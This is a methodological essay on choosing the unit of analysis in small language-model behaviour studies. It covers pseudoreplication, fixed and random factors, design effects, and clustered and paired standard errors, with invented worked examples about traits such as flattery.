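# Choosing the unit of analysis in small studies of language-model behaviour: scenarios, model lineages and the inference each supports

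## What counts as one observation in a model behaviour study

The unit of analysis in a study is whatever the researchers count as one independent observation when they test a result. It is usually a person in an opinion poll and a patient in a drug trial. Studies of how language models behave have no such obvious unit. These models are the programs behind chatbots, and they produce text in reply to text. A researcher can very easily get another output from the same model, so a study can include thousands of outputs but cover only a handful of situations and models.

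Studies of this kind measure a trait, meaning a behavioural tendency such as flattering the user or hiding a mistake, by the share of outputs that show it or by their average score on a scale. With 5,000 outputs from each of two models, a gap of two percentage points is enough to pass a standard significance test. Whether researchers can use that gap to predict how the models would behave elsewhere depends on how many of the 10,000 outputs are separate pieces of evidence, and on what each piece is evidence of.

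### The data table

The results file of a behaviour study usually looks something like this invented one.

| Lineage | Model | Scenario | Prompt | Run | Trait shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A-large | Boss wants praise for a bad report | Wording 1 | 1 | yes |
| A | A-large | Boss wants praise for a bad report | Wording 1 | 2 | no |
| A | A-large | Boss wants praise for a bad report | Wording 2 | 1 | yes |
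| A | A-small | Boss wants praise for a bad report | Wording 1 | 1 | yes |
| B | B-large | Boss wants praise for a bad report | Wording 1 | 1 | no |
| B | B-large | Customer asks about a missed deadline | Wording 1 | 1 | no |

Each row of data is a run, which is one sampled output from one model in response to one prompt. Runs of the same prompt differ because sampling is partly random. A prompt is the exact text the model receives. A scenario is the situation a prompt describes, and several prompts can present the same scenario in different wordings. A lineage is a set of models that resemble one another because they share a developer, a base model or a training pipeline. A study of four models on six scenarios, with three wordings of each scenario and 50 runs per wording for each model, has 3,600 rows but still only six scenarios and four models, perhaps from two developers.

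Factors are the columns that sort rows into groups, and they can be nested or crossed. Runs are nested in scenarios because each run belongs to only one scenario, and models are nested in lineages because each model belongs to only one lineage. Models and scenarios are crossed because every model is tested on every scenario. Crossing helps researchers compare models, since a scenario that affects all of them equally doesn't change the differences between them.

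In *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025) used a design with both features to test how well older text-classification models spot sexism in English and Spanish tweets. Six of the models were monolingual and nested in three architectures, two per architecture. Each model was tested on three tasks under two scoring modes, so the 36 scores came from only six models. A cluster is a group of data rows that resemble one another because they share a source, such as a model or an architecture.

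### One scenario, one hundred runs

Take the smallest study possible: one model and one prompt for one scenario, run 100 times. Suppose the trait appears in 70 runs. The standard error of that 70% is the amount by which the figure would typically vary if someone repeated the whole study many times. For a share $p$ out of $n$ independent runs it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046,$$

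or 4.6 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 61% to 79%. The "95%" describes the procedure: if many researchers repeated the study and each computed an interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. With 10,000 runs the margin would shrink to less than one point.

The true value here is the share of all possible runs of this prompt on this model that show the trait. A second scenario might bring out the trait in 5% of runs or in 95%. The hundred rows all come from one scenario, so they don't measure how scenarios differ, and neither would a million runs of the same prompt.

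Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, describes the same problem in a lake study. An ecologist who wants to know how fast maple leaves rot at a depth of one metre fills eight nylon bags with leaves and leaves them all at one spot for a month. The average is fine for that spot but a poor estimate for the whole one-metre contour, because the eight bags give no information about how the rate varies from point to point. If the ecologist puts eight more bags at a single spot ten metres down, a significance test on the sixteen bags is legitimate, but it can only show that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. Laboratory biologists meet the problem when they run the same assay several times on each blood sample. Parsons, Teare and Sitch, in *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research*, point out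 that the repeats "tell us nothing useful about the variability between samples".

A one-scenario study can still be useful. If the claim is that a model *can* behave in some way, one scenario in which it does so is enough to show it. Hurlbert similarly calls experiments with a single lake or watershed per treatment neither surprising nor bad, but he objects to the significance tests that people then apply to them.

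### Dividing by the square root of the number of rows

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. In the usual tests, the p-value and the confidence interval both depend on the standard error, so a standard error that is too small makes the interval too narrow and the p-value too low.

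The familiar recipe for the standard error of an average is to take the standard deviation of the rows, $\sigma$, and divide it by the square root of their number, $n$. The recipe comes from adding up variances (a variance is a squared standard deviation). For independent rows the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances, $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the average divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$, and the square root of that is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For rows that resemble one another there is an extra term for every pair:

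$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \neq j} \text{Cov}(i,j)$$

The covariance of two rows is positive when they tend to fall on the same side of the overall average. In the worst case, all $n$ rows are copies of one another. The covariance term then adds back all the variance that averaging removed, so the average of a hundred rows is exactly as uncertain as one row.

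Winter and Grice (2021), in *Independence and generalizability in linguistics*, define two observations as independent if knowing where one lies relative to the population mean gives no information about where the other lies. The choice of population mean is important in behaviour studies because the same runs can be independent around one mean and not around another. Two runs of one prompt are independent around that prompt's rate. If the rate is known to be 70%, a "yes" on the first run does not change the odds of a "yes" on the second. The runs are not independent around the average over all scenarios, because a "yes" on the first suggests that this scenario is one of the provoking ones, which makes another "yes" more likely. A hundred runs of one prompt are therefore a hundred independent observations for estimating that prompt's rate, but close to a single observation for estimating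 the average over all scenarios.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that over a wide range of scenarios a model shows a trait 50% of the time on average, and that the rates of individual scenarios scatter around this with a standard deviation of 20 points. A researcher draws five scenarios and runs each 200 times, for 1,000 rows. The square-root recipe gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The correct variance has one part that shrinks with the number of scenarios and another that shrinks with the number of rows:

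$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{5} + \frac{0.21}{1000}} \approx 0.091$$

That is 9.1 points, almost six times as much. (The 0.04 is the square of 20 points, and the 0.21 is the rest of the total row variance of 0.25. Statisticians call the ratio of the correct variance to the row-based one the design effect.) If the researcher does 10,000 runs per scenario, the recipe's figure falls to 0.2 points, but the correct figure falls only to 8.9.

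Winter and Grice give a similar example with people in place of scenarios. They plot 28 data points in which a response falls as a predictor rises, and a straight line through them has a narrow interval around its slope. But the points come from only four people, so the sample size for people is four. When the analysis lets each person have their own line, the interval becomes much wider.

### Fixed and random factors

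The 9.1-point figure is correct only if the five scenarios represent a wider set. If the researcher cares only about those five, variation between scenarios adds no uncertainty, and a standard error calculated from the runs alone is correct.

Statisticians express this difference by calling a factor fixed or random. A factor is fixed when the levels in the study are the only ones of interest. A company that has to choose between two particular models treats "model" as fixed, since no third model is on offer. A factor is random when its levels stand for others that the researcher could have drawn. Someone who writes twelve scenarios about dishonesty at work, in order to learn about dishonesty at work, treats "scenario" as random. (The word does not require that anyone literally drew the scenarios by lot, though it does require that they can pass for such a draw.)

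The same column can be treated as fixed or random. In Winter and Grice's example, a linguist who compares two named dialects treats dialect as fixed, while one who wants to generalise across dialects should treat it as random. The label depends on the target of inference, which is the wider set of scenarios or models that a conclusion is to cover, so it can't be determined from the data table alone.

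### Earlier encounters in psychology and ecology

Psychologists who study language encountered this problem with words. Coleman described it in 1964, and Clark gave it its usual name, the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Two experimenters hold opposite beliefs about whether people perform some task better on nouns or on verbs, when in fact there is no difference. Each tests a group of participants on a random set of nouns and verbs and finds a significant difference in the expected direction. The differences are real for the words tested, but each experimenter treated a sample of words as though it were the whole language.

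I think the worst feature of the example is that each result would replicate with new participants who saw the same words used to obtain it. Rerunning an old set of prompts on the same model is a replication of this kind.

Using simulations, Forster and Dickinson found in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* that two common tests, one averaging over words and the other over participants, can produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. For an intended rate of 5%, that means a false positive at least half the time.

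Ecologists call this error pseudoreplication, a term from Hurlbert. It means testing for an effect against the wrong kind of variation for the hypothesis. Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies published since 1960 and found the error in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

One of his examples shows how extra samples can produce a false treatment effect. Two halves of a field have slightly different beetle densities, 52 and 50 per square metre. An ecologist sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then counts the beetles in both. With 3 samples per half, the chance of a significant "herbicide effect" is 6%. With 30 it is 16%, and it approaches certainty as the samples multiply, because the halves already differ. If the ecologist instead assigns the herbicide at random to many small plots, the chance stays at 5% however many plots there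 are. Runs of a single scenario are like samples from half a field. Two models that are equally prone to a trait on average will rarely be exactly equal in any one scenario, and enough runs will make that difference statistically significant.

Hurlbert distinguished several kinds of pseudoreplication, and the "sacrificial" kind most closely matches a typical behaviour study. The researcher has several real units per group but pools their data before the test, which sacrifices the information about how the units vary. His invented example asks whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles. Two of four plots get fox-proof fences. Males make up 63% and 56% of the catch in one pair of plots, and 60% and 43% in the other. Pooling the animals gives 61% against 44%, and the difference is significant (p < 0.05) in a chi-square test, which compares counts and assumes that every animal is independent.

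Nearly all of that difference comes from one plot, which supplied 227 of the 303 animals. Weighting the plots equally gives 59.5% versus 51.5%. Hurlbert recommends a test on the plots themselves, such as a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation among the units being averaged. A t-test on his four percentages gives a p-value of about 0.5. A behaviour study that runs every scenario equally often avoids unequal weights, but testing the pooled runs still ignores the variation between scenarios.

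### An early application to GPT-4

Ball and colleagues applied Clark's argument to language models in 2024. They mainly tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so its scores are only of historical interest, but the study's design is still instructive. They asked the model to count how often "mango" appeared in a list of mangoes and peaches, with 500 trials per condition and a new random list for each trial. Then they changed details that would make no difference to a person.

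One wording put the question before the list, and the other put it after. With ten-item lists, accuracy was 89.0% for the question-first wording and 96.6% for the list-first wording. With twenty items, it was 48.2% and 76.2%. The usual 95% margin for the 48.2% result is about 4.4 points either way, so the rewording changed accuracy by more than six times the margin. Replacing the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra" in the question-first wording lowered twenty-item accuracy to 29.6%.

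The 500 trials were a fair sample of lists, and the usual margin of error was correct for GPT-4's performance on such lists under that wording. Ball and colleagues argue that it is only a lower bound on the margin for "how well GPT-4 counts", because it leaves out the variation between wordings and between things to count. The true margin can't be determined from their data, because two wordings are enough to show that wording matters but far too few to measure how much results vary between wordings.

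Newer work on values finds shifts similar to those in counting tasks, even though questions about traits, unlike counting, mostly have no right answer. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave twenty models short scenarios with two defensible choices and took the scenario as the unit of analysis, citing Hurlbert's sacrificial pseudoreplication among their reasons. They report that changes such as the model's assigned role or the scenario's topic moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, while the order of the models largely held. If that is right, the statement that a model chooses one side 60% of the time means little without the set of scenarios used, but a ranking of models may generalise better to other scenarios.

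## Deciding what the result should generalise to

One results file can support claims of different breadth, and the unit of analysis depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher tests six models, each from a different developer and lineage, on eight scenarios in which an assistant has made a mistake at work. The trait being measured is covering up the mistake. Three of the developers let anyone download their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the other three only sell access. The researcher runs each model 100 times on each scenario, so the file has 4,800 rows.

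### Four claims from one table

The narrowest claim is that model X covers up mistakes more often than model Y in these eight scenarios. Models and scenarios are both fixed, and the unit of analysis is the run.

Most readers want to know whether X covers up more often than Y in workplace scenarios of this kind. For this question, the models are still fixed but the scenarios are random. The unit of analysis is the scenario, and each one contributes a single number, the difference between X's and Y's cover-up rates.

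The researcher might instead claim that open-weight lineages cover up more often than closed ones in these eight scenarios. The scenarios are then fixed, and the lineages are random because they stand for other lineages of the same type. The unit of analysis is the lineage, so each group has three observations. If a developer had several models in the study, the researcher would average their scores into one, because related models tend to behave alike.

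The broadest claim is that open-weight lineages cover up more often than closed ones in scenarios of this kind. This claim generalises to new lineages and new scenarios, so both are treated as random and no single column can serve as the unit of analysis. The study has six lineages and eight scenarios, and adding scenarios can't make up for having too few lineages.

Some assumed numbers show how much the choice matters. Let the variance of runs within a scenario be 0.21. Let the gap between X and Y vary across scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the gap between the two types with one of 10 points. Finally, let lineages of the same type differ in their averages on these scenarios with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard errors for the four claims, from narrowest to broadest, are then

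$$
\begin{aligned}
\sqrt{\tfrac{2 \times 0.21}{800}} &\approx 0.023 \\
\sqrt{\tfrac{0.15^2}{8} + \tfrac{2 \times 0.21}{800}} &\approx 0.058 \\
\sqrt{\tfrac{2 \times 0.12^2}{3} + \tfrac{2 \times 0.21}{2400}} &\approx 0.099 \\
\sqrt{\tfrac{2 \times 0.12^2}{3} + \tfrac{0.10^2}{8} + \tfrac{2 \times 0.21}{2400}} &\approx 0.105
\end{aligned}
$$

A gap of 12 points is more than five standard errors for the narrowest claim and about two when the scenarios are treated as random. For either claim about types of lineage, it is only slightly more than one standard error. If the researcher pooled all the rows by type and treated them as independent, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and the gap would appear to be more than eight standard errors.

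Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, puts this decision in the first of six stages, where researchers state what type of claim the study will support. Lin also separates the unit of analysis from two other units that people tend to confuse with it. The unit of observation is a single response, and the experimental unit is the smallest entity the researcher independently samples or manipulates. Averaging 20 runs per model into one mean makes the model the unit of analysis, even though each response is still a separate observation.

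For comparisons of several models, Lin names the model as the experimental unit. That suits the two claims about types of lineage, but not a comparison of X with Y, which would have only one observation on each side, too few for a test. For studies with very few models, Lin advises treating differences between models as descriptions of the models tested, and basing any generalisation on independent items from a defined population of questions. In the terms used here, that means fixed models and random scenarios.

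### The dispute over models

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats models as fixed, and items (the individual test cases) and prompt wordings as random. Items and prompts are random because the target is all those that someone might have drawn. Much of the paper is about judges, which are language models that score text. Models are fixed because researchers usually select judges on purpose and don't want to generalise to a population of models. Messing also treats temperature, which controls how random a model's sampling is, as fixed and compares it to a dose.

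The argument is stronger still for someone who has to choose between named models to deploy. But the fixed level is then one version of a model, on one date, with one set of settings, rather than the model's name. Lin warns that providers silently update the models behind a name, and cites large performance shifts between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4.

A researcher who declares a factor fixed has to calculate the confidence interval on that basis. Messing's formula for the variance of an average score includes a term for differences between judges, so the interval is wide enough to generalise to judges outside the study. If the target is only the panel of judges used, that interval is too wide. In Messing's simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the fixed-panel value 99–100% of the time. An interval for a fixed panel would keep the same judges and wordings and resample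 only the test cases.

Messing analysed 141 items from the AILuminate safety benchmark, with three judges, and found that differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance. If the result only needs to hold for these three judges, that share isn't uncertainty, and leaving it out would make the interval about a quarter narrower.

Test tasks raise the same issue. Terminal-Bench 2.0 measures how well models carry out tasks through a computer's command line. The intervals on its leaderboard reflect only repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, so they suit a claim about these models on these tasks. These intervals overlap for 12 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's intervals treat the tasks as a random sample and also allow for differences between harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. They overlap for all 16 pairs.

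One reason to treat models as a random factor is that a title referring to "language models" leads readers to expect the finding to hold for the next model too. Named models are also withdrawn quickly, and a result that applies only to a withdrawn model is of little use to anyone choosing one today. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, points out that every study of language models tests a sample of model instances, sometimes only one. The field has no agreed principles for deciding which findings carry over to other models.

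Trott took four sizes of the Pythia model family, each trained nine times from different random starting points, and measured when a simple component that directs attention to the preceding piece of text appeared during training. The timing was very similar across the nine versions of each size and still quite similar across sizes, though the component appeared earlier in larger models. This is encouraging for generalising within a lineage. But all 36 models belong to one family, and the component is part of a model's internal workings, so the result is weak evidence about behavioural traits in other lineages.

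A third position is to interpret each interval narrowly and rely on replication to support the wider claim. Marks and Vollberg (2026) do this in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. For each of the nine models in the main study, they created 30 "LLM-participants" per condition, each a separate series of runs with its own random seed. Unlike the participants in a psychology experiment, who are different people, these are repeats on one model, as Marks and Vollberg plainly state. Each interval therefore applies to one model configuration under their prompts, and any broader conclusion depends on whether the result recurs across models, framings and ways of asking.

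Their results show why that restriction matters. When Gemini 3 Flash rated outcomes one at a time, its fitted rating was 24.3 points stronger for a £1 gain than for a £1 loss (95% interval 23.6 to 24.9). For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was −1.3 points (−1.9 to −0.7). Both intervals are little more than a point wide, but the estimates are more than 25 points apart, so neither interval would have helped predict the other model's result.

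The evidence for a general pattern is that eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly. That count somewhat overstates the evidence, because the nine models come from only six developers.

For most small studies, treating the models as fixed is the better choice, though the title and abstract should then name them. Three or four models provide very little information about how models in general vary, and Lin considers all clustered methods highly unreliable with fewer than about five clusters. A researcher who wants to write about "language models" or "open-weight models" has to treat lineages as random and accept the wider interval.

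### Sampling and assignment

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2023) rejects the common rule in applied statistics of using a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within groups, whenever such correlation is present. Suppose someone estimates average income from a random sample of individuals. Incomes within a state are correlated, but the sample was drawn by person, not by state, so the ordinary standard error is correct and clustering by state makes the confidence interval needlessly wide.

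Abadie and colleagues give two reasons to cluster. The researcher may have sampled only some of the clusters, or a treatment may have been assigned to whole clusters at a time.

The first reason applies to scenarios. When every scenario has the same number of runs, the part of their variance formula that comes from sampling clusters reduces to

$$(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_d^2}{S},$$

where $S$ is the number of scenarios in the study, $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the gap between models across scenarios, and $q$ is the fraction of all relevant scenarios that the study includes. If the eight scenarios are the only ones of interest, $q$ is 1 and the term vanishes. If they stand for an endless supply, $q$ is close to 0 and the whole term counts.

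Some cases fall in between. A company might list 16 situations that its chatbot must handle and test a random eight of them. Then $q$ is 0.5, and the standard error for X against Y in the invented study is 4.4 points, compared with 2.3 for fixed scenarios and 5.8 for an endless supply.

The term is also zero if there is no model-by-scenario interaction, meaning that the gap between the models is the same in every scenario. A researcher can estimate this interaction from the data, but not $q$, which depends on what they want to conclude.

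Clustering when there is no need for it can overstate the uncertainty in a result. Abadie and colleagues estimated the earnings gap between people with and without some college education from census records of 2.6 million people, grouped by the 50 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia. The standard error was 0.0012 when they treated people as independent and 0.0269 when they clustered by state. Their own method, which accounts for every state being in the data, gave 0.0035. In simulations based on the same records, the intervals that ignored states contained the true value only 47% of the time. The clustered intervals always contained it, because they were several times too wide.

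Assignment matters most for claims about lineages. If all the farmers in a village receive the same treatment, researchers should cluster by village, even if they drew the farmers at random. Publishing weights is like a treatment that a developer gives to a whole lineage. There are few enough developers that a study could include every lineage of interest, and the gap between open and closed lineages would then be a plain fact about those lineages, uncertain only because of the runs. The claim that openness *makes* models behave differently is another matter. It concerns what each lineage would have done under the opposite policy, so the lineage remains the unit. (Clustering doesn't solve the further problem that nobody chose the open developers by lot, and they may differ from the closed ones in other ways.)

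The same reasoning applies to experiments on a single model. If a researcher adds a warning to the prompts in four scenarios but not the other four, the scenario is the unit for judging the warning's effect. If the researcher runs all eight scenarios with and without the warning, this reason to cluster by scenario disappears, although wanting to generalise to other scenarios would be another reason.

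These results assume a large number of clusters. They help a researcher decide whether to cluster, but a clustered standard error may still be inaccurate with only eight scenarios.

### Scenarios that nobody drew at random

There is no list of all possible scenarios about mistakes at work. Researchers make up scenarios or have a model write them, and they test whichever models they can access. One could object that neither the scenarios nor the models are ever a random sample, so treating either factor as random relies on a false assumption.

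In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni argues that a verbal hypothesis and its statistical test must refer to roughly the same set of hypothetical observations, and that most tests in psychology fail this condition. Psychologists routinely treat participants as random, but Yarkoni observes that few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly mean to generalise over them. By this standard, a researcher who says that scenarios can't be treated as random because they weren't randomly sampled must limit the conclusion to the eight scenarios studied. Few psychologists sample participants randomly either, but they still use the person rather than the answer as the unit of analysis. The lack of random sampling is a reason for more caution about a wider claim, so it would be odd to support that claim with the narrower interval that comes from treating scenarios as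 fixed.

If one person wrote all eight scenarios, the spread among them reflects that person's ideas, and another writer's scenarios might vary more. A scenario-level interval is therefore weaker evidence for a claim that extends to other writers' scenarios, and it is safer to treat its width as a minimum.

A critic of Yarkoni could reply that nobody can define the full set of possible scenarios, and that experiments often test a theory, which a single well-chosen case can refute. This is a good defence of experiments whose theory makes a firm prediction for every case, but it helps much less with trait comparisons. "X covers up mistakes more often than Y" is a claim about an average over some set of scenarios, however roughly the researcher describes that set.

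The result can depend on which prompt wordings the researcher includes. Messing requires that all wordings of a prompt measure the same thing, with the same task and answer format. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, four such wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. Messing left out a fifth wording, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of the responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Including it and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

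Leaving out prompts that don't specify an answer format is reasonable if the question is how much the model knows, but it would be a mistake for a developer whose users rarely specify one. Researchers should therefore write down a definition of "a scenario of this kind" before they see any results, in enough detail that someone else could write new scenarios from it. If someone does and the gap between the models remains, the wider claim no longer depends on one writer's scenarios.

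### Choosing from the wording of the claim

The simplest way to choose is to draft the sentence for the abstract and find the row that matches it. The standard errors come from the invented study.

| Sentence in the abstract | Scenarios | Models or lineages | Unit of analysis | Standard error | If the study has too little for this claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X shows the trait more often than Y in these eight scenarios | fixed | fixed | run | 2.3 points | Do more runs |
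| X shows the trait more often than Y in scenarios of this kind | random | fixed | scenario | 5.8 points | With one scenario, describe that scenario and claim nothing wider |
| Open-weight lineages show the trait more often than closed ones in these eight scenarios | fixed | random | lineage | 9.9 points | With one lineage per type, name the models and drop the types |
| Open-weight lineages show the trait more often than closed ones in scenarios of this kind | random | random | lineage and scenario together | 10.5 points | Treat whichever factor has only one level as fixed, and name that level in the sentence |

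## Testing a difference between two models when scenarios are few

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether model A flatters users more often than model B. Both models answer the same eight scenarios, 25 times each. The invented results below give the number of runs, out of 25, in which each model flattered the user.

| Scenario | Model A | Model B | Difference in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 7 | +60 points |
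| 2 | 19 | 7 | +48 |
| 3 | 14 | 9 | +20 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | +8 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | −4 |
| 7 | 9 | 11 | −8 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | +4 |
| All | 90 of 200 (45%) | 58 of 200 (29%) | +16 |

### Two tests of the same 400 runs

The usual test for two percentages treats all 400 runs as independent. The two models together flattered in 37% of runs, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{0.37 \times 0.63 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{200} + \tfrac{1}{200}\right)} \approx 0.048.$$

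The 16-point gap is 3.3 standard errors, which gives p = 0.0009 and a 95% interval from 7 to 25 points. These figures are about right if the claim is only about these eight scenarios. A calculation that keeps the scenarios separate gives a slightly smaller standard error, 4.4 points.

If the claim is about scenarios of this kind, each scenario contributes one number, the difference in its row. A paired t-test compares the average of these eight differences with how much they vary. Their standard deviation is 25.1 points, so the standard error is $25.1/\sqrt{8} \approx 8.9$ points and t = 1.80. Because eight numbers give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, the 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors either side of the average instead of 1.96. It runs from −5 to 37 points, and p = 0.11.

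Eight scenarios that vary this much are too few to tell whether the models differ in how prone they are to flattery. The interval includes both no difference and a gap twice as large as the one observed, so the p-value doesn't show that the models are equally prone to it.

Model A flattered in 32 more runs than model B, and 27 of those came from scenarios 1 and 2. Without these two scenarios, the rates would be 33% for A and 29% for B. Sampling error doesn't explain the 60-point difference in scenario 1, which is more than five times its standard error. Something about that scenario brings out flattery in A and not in B. The researcher would learn more by reading the prompts for scenarios 1 and 2 and writing new ones like them than by rerunning all eight scenarios.

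The t-test depends on how consistent the differences are as well as how large. If A had led by 20 points in each of the first three scenarios, with the other five unchanged, the average gap would have been only 7.5 points, but t would have risen to 1.86.

### How much a repeated run is worth

The intraclass correlation, written $\rho$, measures how strongly runs from the same scenario resemble one another. It is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios:

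$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between scenarios}}{\text{variance between scenarios} + \text{variance between runs of a scenario}}$$

It equals 0 when all scenarios have the same rate, and 1 when every scenario always produces the same answer.

For model A, the variance of the eight observed rates is 0.077. Some of that is sampling noise, because each rate is estimated from only 25 runs. The variance between runs of the same scenario averages 0.188, so noise contributes 0.188/25, or about 0.008. That leaves a variance of about 0.070 between scenarios, so $\rho$ is 0.070/(0.070 + 0.188), or 0.27. For model B, whose rates vary much less, $\rho$ is 0.06.

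The design effect follows directly. With $m$ runs per scenario, each run shares a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ with the other $m-1$ runs of its scenario and none with the rest. Adding these covariances to the usual variance of an average gives

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr],$$

and the factor in square brackets is the design effect. For model A it is $1 + 24 \times 0.27$, about 7.5, so the 200 runs tell a researcher as much about A's average rate as 27 independent runs would, each from a different scenario. For model B it is 2.3, and the 200 runs are worth about 85. Unlimited runs of the same eight scenarios would raise A's figure only to about 30, because it can never exceed the number of scenarios divided by $\rho$.

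Correlations in real studies can be much higher. Didenko and colleagues, whose benchmark measures cultural values, ran each of their 225 short scenarios 30 or 50 times per model at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. Repeats were nearly identical, with intraclass correlations from 0.748 to 1.000 across models and a median of 0.985. The design effects ranged from 22.7 to 50.0, so each model's 6,338 to 11,200 usable responses were equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent ones. They therefore averaged the responses into one share per model and scenario, and reported the repeats only as a measure of each model's consistency.

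Lowering the temperature may not make a study more precise, because it can increase variation between questions, which more runs can't reduce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with one-word answers in which the rates for individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. At temperature 0 the model always gives whichever answer it previously gave more often. Variation between runs disappears, but every rate becomes 0 or 1 and the variance between questions triples to 1/4.

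### Clustered and paired standard errors

Miller's paper is mainly about capability benchmarks, which test whether models answer questions correctly, but the formulas apply equally to traits. For a single model, Miller's clustered standard error starts from the ordinary one and adds the resemblance within clusters:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_{i \neq j} h_{ci}\,h_{cj}$$

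Here $h_{ci}$ is the amount by which item $i$ of cluster $c$ scores above the overall average (negative if below). Each product is positive when two items in the same cluster fall on the same side of the average. If items within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel out and the ordinary standard error remains. If they are identical, each cluster counts as one observation. The design effect makes the same correction but, unlike the clustered formula, assumes that clusters are equally large and share one correlation. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

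For two models that answer the same items, the paired standard error comes from the differences $d_i$ between their scores and the average difference $\bar d$:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

An item here is a question. If a model answers it several times, the model's score on that item is the average score of those answers. In the flattery study, each scenario has a single prompt, so the scenario is the item and this formula gives the 8.9 points of the paired t-test.

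A study with several wordings per scenario needs both corrections. The items are then the wordings and the clusters are the scenarios:

$$SE_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \sum_i \sum_j (d_{i,c} - \bar d)(d_{j,c} - \bar d)}$$

This formula works well with hundreds of clusters, but with eight it gives a standard error that is slightly too small. On the flattery data, with the runs as items, it gives 8.3 points instead of 8.9, because in effect it divides by 8 where the t-test divides by 7. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the interval runs from −0.3 to 32 points and barely includes zero. The t-test's interval of −5 to 37 is safer.

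The benefit of pairing depends on how well the models agree about which scenarios are provoking. The paired standard error can also be calculated from each model's own standard error and the correlation $r$ between their scores:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

The standard errors across the eight scenario rates are 9.8 points for A and 4.9 for B, and the correlation between the two sets of rates is 0.43. Without pairing, the standard error of the gap would be 11.0 points. Pairing lowers it to 8.9, which cuts the variance by about a third. Readers can do this calculation for a published comparison if the paper reports the correlation, as Miller recommends.

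### The variation that pairing leaves

Scenario 8 provoked little flattery from either model, and scenario 3 provoked a fair amount from both. Differences of this kind affect A and B alike, so they disappear when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other. What remains is the model-by-scenario interaction, the extent to which the gap itself changes from scenario to scenario, along with the noise from having only 25 runs. With $\sigma_d$ for the standard deviation of the true gap across scenarios, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ for the run variances of the two models,

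$$SE_{\text{paired}}^2 = \frac{1}{S}\left(\sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{m}\right).$$

In the flattery study, the bracketed term is 0.063, of which 0.015 is run noise and 0.048 is the interaction. The true gap therefore varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of about 22 points, more than the average gap of 16. Unlimited runs would remove the run noise but lower the standard error only from 8.9 to 7.7 points. If there were no interaction, the standard error would be 4.4 points.

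*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the size of such interactions in real models. In an exploratory experiment, nine models wrote about 100 topics in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script and a plain request. Automatic classifiers scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits, which gave 45 averages per trait, one for each model in each context. Differences between models accounted for 40% of the variance in these averages, differences between contexts for another 40%, and the interaction for 19.8%. The interaction's share ranged from 9% for surprise to 41% for anger.

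For someone comparing models, 19.8% understates the interaction, because pairing removes the 40% of variance that comes from context and the interaction makes up a third of the remainder. For joy, models accounted for 9% of the variance, contexts for 71% and the interaction for 21%. About 70% of the variance between models within a context was therefore specific to that context, so a ranking on joy from one context would poorly predict the rankings in others.

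There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Because there is only one average per model and context, the interaction share also includes any sampling noise remaining after 500 texts. The differences were also small in absolute terms, with a median of 0.3 percentage points from a reference text. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that such rankings are noisy, not that models behave very differently across contexts.

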